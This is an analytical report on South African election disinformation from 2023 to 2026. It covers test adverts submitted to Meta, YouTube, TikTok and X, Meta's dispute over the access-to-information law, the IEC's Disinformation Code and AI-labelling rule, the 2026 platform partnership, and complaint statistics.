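The Legal Resources Centre ran the 2023 tests with Global Witness, an international campaign group. They submitted adverts that broke the platforms' rules, waited to see whether the companies approved them, and then deleted them before publication so that the public would not see them.

The first test used 38 adverts containing real examples of hate speech against migrants and refugees, including calls to kill them. Ten each were in English and Afrikaans, and nine each were in Xhosa and Zulu. Global Witness' *We need to kill them* (2023) reported in June that YouTube and TikTok had approved all 38. Facebook rejected one advert in English and Afrikaans but approved it in Xhosa and Zulu. The test took place shortly before the companies signed the framework, so it indicates how their systems worked at the outset.

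Later that year, the two organisations submitted 40 adverts containing abuse of women journalists to the same three platforms and X. Global Witness found that Facebook and TikTok approved all 40 within a day. YouTube also approved them all, although it limited the audience for 21. X halted two English adverts and let the other 38 through.

Meta replied to both tests that the adverts broke its rules, that people and machines make mistakes, and that it can review an advert again after it goes live. Google did not reply to either test, and X did not reply to the one that included it. In response to the second test, TikTok said that its automated system had correctly flagged the adverts but a human moderator had wrongly overruled it. Global Witness blamed poor automated systems and called for more investment in human moderators, but if TikTok's account is right, the problem in its case was the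 quality of human review.

Before the 2024 election, the Legal Resources Centre used the same method to test election disinformation. Dass and colleagues report that it made sixteen 15-second videos and submitted them to YouTube and TikTok. After 24 hours, each platform had approved fifteen and rejected one. According to Jean-Andre Deenik, also of the Centre, the false information both platforms accepted included the wrong election date. Neither account includes a reply from the companies.

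This is a poor result, but it does not measure how the platforms handled ordinary posts. A company reviews an advert before publishing it. An ordinary post usually goes live immediately, and the company may remove it later if its software detects a problem or a user, fact-checker or trusted flagger reports it. The public never saw the test videos, so could not report them. The Centre also did not send them through Real411, so the test does not show how TikTok or YouTube treated MMA's referrals.

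Companies may also check adverts again after approving them. When Global Witness ran a similar test in the United States in October 2024, a TikTok spokesman told Fortune (2024) that four adverts had wrongly passed "the first stage of moderation" but had never run. This defence is hard to assess because the researchers delete their adverts before any later check could take place.

Adverts should be easier to control than posts because a platform can finish checking an advert before publishing it. TikTok had a further reason to reject the South African videos, since it bans all paid political advertising.

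TikTok and YouTube did better in a 2024 test in the United Kingdom, where Global Witness found that they rejected every advert or suspended the accounts that submitted them. YouTube caught 14 of 16 adverts in Ireland but none in India, while TikTok caught none in Ireland. These results suggest that both platforms were capable of stopping more than one false election advert in sixteen. They do not prove that the companies made less effort in South Africa, because the adverts differed from country to country.

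## Disclosure disputes, a binding code and a second partnership, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders could find out how the platforms enforced their rules in South Africa by submitting test adverts. The Campaign for Free Expression (CFE), a South African campaign group, took a more direct approach and asked the companies before the 2024 vote what they were doing to protect the election.

### Requests for the platforms' election plans

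CFE also asked Meta and other large social media and search companies how they were preventing hate speech, disinformation and harassment, particularly of women journalists. According to the Press Council's *Investigation launched into Meta’s attempt to avoid South African law*, Meta said in broad terms that it had taken steps on these problems, but gave few details.

CFE then applied formally under the Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA), which lets people request records from public and private bodies. Anyone requesting a private company's records must show that they need them to exercise or protect a right, and CFE relied on South Africans' right to vote in safety.

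Meta argued that PAIA did not apply to it. The company had an office and staff in South Africa, but its head office and data were elsewhere. CFE took the dispute to the Information Regulator, Pansy Tlakula, whose office enforces the Act. In August 2024, after a preliminary investigation, Tlakula rejected Meta's argument and found that CFE had a prima facie right to the information. A full investigation would establish what Meta had to provide.

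If a company could avoid PAIA by keeping its records abroad, the Act would cover hardly any global platforms, however many South Africans used them. Meta's position has some practical force, since a regulator will find it harder to obtain documents from another country. But difficulty in enforcing the Act does not show that Meta is exempt from it.

Google, X and TikTok also refused CFE's applications, saying they were not based in South Africa, and CFE took those cases to the regulator too. Google, Meta and TikTok, the three companies that had signed the 2023 framework, had therefore all resisted a formal request for information about how they were protecting the election. This did not obviously break the framework, because its published terms did not require them to answer questions from the public.

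The Press Council's account ends in August 2024, when the full investigation was still to come and there was no ruling on the other three companies. The election had taken place more than two months earlier, so even a quick victory for CFE could not have helped voters in 2024.

### What Media Monitoring Africa wanted to change

Media Monitoring Africa (MMA), which has since renamed itself Moxii Africa, had its own difficulty getting information from the platforms. Its July 2024 report to the IEC recommended:

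- an electoral code on disinformation, built around Real411;
- a revised framework with the platforms;
- more disclosure by the platforms;
- renewed approaches to X;
- stable funding.

Almost two years later, the IEC was still working on the first two. In May 2026 Victor Shale, its deputy chief executive for outreach, told Heard (2026), in *‘We’re always behind’*, that the measures from 2024 would not be adequate for the local elections in November. The IEC had met Google, Meta and TikTok and hoped to agree "a concrete plan of action" with them. It was also recruiting people who could analyse online activity, although Shale expected the problem would always be bigger than a publicly funded body could afford to tackle.

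Shale was more pessimistic about disclosure. When Heard asked whether the IEC could make platforms reveal payments to influencers, he replied, "We can't force platforms to disclose." The IEC can enforce the Electoral Act and the Political Party Funding Act, but the funding rules rely on parties and donors to declare donations. Shale said that influencer disclosures were a matter for advertising and communications regulators. A party could therefore get around the rules by using influencers who didn't disclose who was paying them.

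Shale also said that campaigns were moving from the "mega-influencers" of 2024 to networks of much smaller accounts. These are harder to detect, and the IEC had no real way to monitor them. Without information from the platforms, it would often have to rely on journalists, researchers or the public to notice a paid campaign.

### The Disinformation Code

The IEC acted on the recommendation for an electoral code. When it launched its local election campaign in May 2026, it promised to publish a draft for comment. It published the draft on 30 June and later extended the comment deadline by a week, to 29 July. The final Disinformation Code took effect on 4 September, two months before the vote.

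The Electoral Commission of South Africa (IEC) explained that the Code covers parties, candidates and anyone who acts on their instruction, with their authority or for reward. It applies to paid and unpaid communication, online and offline. The words "for reward" partly address Shale's concern because they extend the Code to influencers whom parties pay, but the IEC still has to find out about the payment.

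Parties and candidates must:

- check information for accuracy before sharing it;
- publicly retract and correct false or misleading information within 36 hours of becoming aware of it;
- report online disinformation to Real411 within 36 hours of becoming aware of it;
- label AI-generated content clearly before distributing it;
- label political advertising so that people can tell who is behind it;
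- avoid fake accounts, bot networks, cyberbullying and doxing, which means publishing someone's private details to expose or harm them.

The Electoral Commission's draft *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026) gave parties 24 hours to correct their own false information and 72 hours to report disinformation from others. These deadlines changed during the consultation, and the final version allows more time for corrections and less for reports.

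The longer correction period is a weakness at the end of a campaign. If a party learns at 8 p.m. the day before an election that it has posted the wrong voting hours, it can wait until 8 a.m. the day after the vote to correct them and still meet the deadline.

The duty to correct is broader than the criminal offence of publishing false election information. It covers misleading as well as false information, and it applies even if the party made an honest mistake. The draft had defined "disinformation" more narrowly. The publisher had to have the same intention that the criminal offence requires, and also had to know that the information was false or have no reasonable grounds for believing it.

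The word "misleading" is likely to cause disputes. The IEC says the Code permits lawful criticism, opinion, fair reporting, satire and parody, but parties will often disagree about whether a slanted claim is opinion or a misleading statement of fact. In the De Lille case, such a dispute took more than two years to go through the courts. A party that thinks its claim was fair has little reason to retract it within 36 hours.

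#### AI labels and criticism of the IEC

Under the AI rule, parties must label synthetic content even if nobody is likely to mistake it for real. The Referendum Party's 2024 AI pictures of Cape Town, for example, would have needed a label. The draft allowed some flexibility in how to label content, depending on its purpose, its likely consequences and how much of it was synthetic.

The rule would not cover someone who made a fake video of a foreign president on their own initiative. This is a large gap, because it was usually supporters who shared the worst posts in 2024. The draft told parties to encourage supporters to comply, but required them to oversee only the communications and platforms they directly controlled. A stricter rule would be hard to justify, since a party cannot control all its supporters.

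The Code also bans disinformation about the IEC and its staff, and requires parties to correct it publicly. The ban is a response to the attacks of 2024, but it meant the IEC was writing rules on what parties could say about it. The draft was broader and also barred parties from supporting views that "improperly undermine" the IEC's credibility, whether by "words, conduct or inaction". Another clause protected lawful criticism, but a party with genuine doubts about a count could reasonably have worried about the word "improperly". The IEC's summary of the final Code mentions only the ban on disinformation.

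#### Sanctions, and who escapes them

Breaching the Disinformation Code carries the same sanctions as breaching the main Electoral Code of Conduct. These sanctions come from the Municipal Electoral Act, according to ITWeb's *IEC gazettes code to tackle election disinformation* (2026). The IEC still cannot impose them itself and must take cases to the Electoral Court. It has rarely done this, and the Code's effectiveness depends largely on whether the IEC becomes more willing to sue.

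On 23 September, party leaders signed a public pledge to follow both codes. SAnews' *Parties and independent candidates pledge to uphold electoral codes* (2026) reported that 136,790 candidates were standing. With that many to monitor, the IEC would depend heavily on complaints from rivals and the public.

The Code does not bind the platforms. The draft's part headed "Specific measures: online platforms" imposed duties only on parties and candidates. They had to monitor their own pages, correct false posts there, including other people's, and keep a record of disinformation that they or their representatives had spread. A candidate who posted a fake video on Facebook could be taken to court, but Meta could decide under its own rules whether to leave the video up.

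In allAfrica's *SA Local Elections Will Test Voters' Ability to Spot Fake News* (2026), Adivhaho Ramaite of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, called the Code a vital step. She welcomed its extension beyond official party statements to the wider networks that circulate political content, but she also wanted the platforms to strengthen their own response.

### The 2026 partnership

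The IEC announced its new agreement with the platforms on 20 October 2026. SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026) described it as a sequel to the 2023 framework, and most of the terms were the same:

| | 2023 framework | 2026 partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, Meta, TikTok | Google, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft |
| Non-profit partner | Media Monitoring Africa | Moxii Africa, the same organisation |
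| Time before the vote | Almost eleven months | 15 days |
| Harmful content | Platforms may apply their own policies | Platforms may apply their own policies |
| IEC referrals | Platforms expected to prioritise them; no published deadline | Platforms expected to prioritise them; no published deadline |
| Confidential user data | No duty to share | No duty to share |
| Binding code on disinformation | None | Partnership "aligned" with the Disinformation Code |

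The biggest change for the worse was the timing, because a working group, awareness campaigns and training for parties are much less useful when they start two weeks before an election. The 2021 agreement had come just as late, so the early start in 2023 now looks like an exception. Some cooperation did begin sooner, as Shale had been meeting the companies since at least May and had urged them to engage before the campaign intensified.

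Microsoft's arrival may help with AI. Abongile Vanda, the company's South African government affairs director, said it would help to counter deceptive AI-generated content and improve people's understanding of AI. But Microsoft owns none of the social media services that attracted most of Real411's complaints.

Sy Mamabolo of the IEC said the partnership gave the commission direct access to the platforms and allowed "instantaneous remedial action". That description is generous because, as in 2023, each platform handles referrals "in line with its policies" and can respond quickly but decide to take no action.

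Formally, the IEC had a larger role in handling complaints than it had in 2024. Real411 would assess each complaint independently and send recommendations to the IEC and the platforms. After its own review, the IEC could refer a case to the Electoral Court or the platform, or issue a public correction. BusinessTech's *New rules to stop politicians from spreading lies in South Africa* (2026) added that Real411 shared all election complaints with the IEC's Directorate for Electoral Offences. People could now also complain through an app, and in eleven official languages.

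MMA had less success with its other recommendations. The terms that SAnews listed do not require companies to publish what they did with referrals or how long they took, and do not commit anyone to paying for Real411. They also omit the advert repository, PADRE, although the partners agreed to cooperate on "other initiatives".

X was absent again. SAnews does not say whether X turned down a second invitation or never received one, and Shale did not name X among the companies the IEC had met.

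### Complaints and false claims in the local elections

According to *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints* (Patel, 2026), the IEC had received more than 700 complaints by the day it announced the partnership. That was well over twice the 286 received during the whole 2024 campaign, and two weeks still remained. But it is unclear when the count began or whether it includes complaints that Real411 would have rejected as out of scope.

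The Disinformation Code may explain part of the increase. Parties now had to report any disinformation they became aware of, and they had a motive to look for it in their rivals' posts. If many of the complaints came from parties, the increase would not mean that ordinary voters were seeing more than twice as much false content.

Patel reported that many complaints involved misused photographs and AI-generated content. A photograph can be misused without AI, for example by presenting an old one as new, so this description does not show what share of the complaints concerned AI.

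Other evidence on AI is also hard to measure. The Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, a South African group that monitors social media, found AI-generated videos, posts and party scorecards on Facebook, X and TikTok before the vote. Its researcher Tom Gshlain told Mzekandaba (2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*) that a convincing fake could cost less than a mobile data bundle. He mentioned a video that appeared to show the late Nelson Mandela advising people not to vote for the African National Congress. But his other examples were fakes of Donald Trump and Joe Biden, who had both featured in the 2024 fakes.

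Gshlain also pointed out that once people know about fakes, a politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated. Labels on synthetic content do not solve this problem, because an unlabelled recording could be genuine or could be a fake whose maker ignored the rule.

The IEC's chairperson, Mosotho Moepya, had warned that false claims would become more local, with "ward-specific deceptions" that used generative AI. A ward is the small area that elects one councillor. Ramaite wrote that community WhatsApp groups and Facebook pages were central to political discussion in wards and that people there often checked very little. A false claim about one ward may reach only a few hundred people, and a national fact-checker might never see it.

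She also cited an IEC survey in which the share of people who felt confident about recognising fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26. Only 18% said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it. The survey gives some reason to doubt MMA's suggestion in 2024 that the public was getting better at spotting falsehoods, although less confident people may also be more careful.

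#### The election-week figures

ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026), published the day after the vote, gave a separate count of 34 complaints about disinformation and misinformation, incitement, hate speech and harassment. ITWeb did not give the dates for this count. It cannot cover the whole campaign, given the earlier total of more than 700, and probably covers the days around the vote.

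X was still the main source of complaints, with 20 of the 34 (58.8%), followed by TikTok with 8 (23.5%) and Facebook and WhatsApp with 3 each (8.8% each). The companies in the partnership therefore owned the services behind 14 complaints, or 41%, compared with 32% of all complaints in 2024. The difference amounts to about three complaints, so it is weak evidence of a change.

#### Attacks on the election itself

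Mamabolo told journalists that attempts to cast doubt on the integrity of the process were growing. Some people had posted videos of presiding officers and other IEC staff without context and claimed that they showed something improper. He asked the public to check the context before sharing such posts. A genuine video with a false caption needs no AI label, and software that detects synthetic images will not catch it. To show that it is misleading, someone has to find out what the official was doing.

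A week before the vote, Tshikota and Bird (2026) had also warned, in *Misinformation, disinformation and the threat to electoral integrity*, that the IEC was becoming a target of campaigns to discredit the election. The public may be receptive to such campaigns. Shale cited survey results in which only 32% of people nationally, and 20% in KwaZulu-Natal, trusted the IEC. False results in KwaZulu-Natal had already worried MMA in 2024.

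The Disinformation Code applied only until the results were declared, so it gives the IEC little help with claims made afterwards. That is when a losing party has most reason to allege rigging, and politicians were still making such allegations about the 2024 election two years later. To counter similar claims about the 2026 count, the IEC would have to rely on public rebuttals and the older law.

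In 2024 MMA delivered its full report on Real411 about two months after the vote. If Moxii Africa follows the same timetable, its report on the local elections will appear in early 2027. Readers will be able to compare the two elections properly only if that report gives the dates each count covers.
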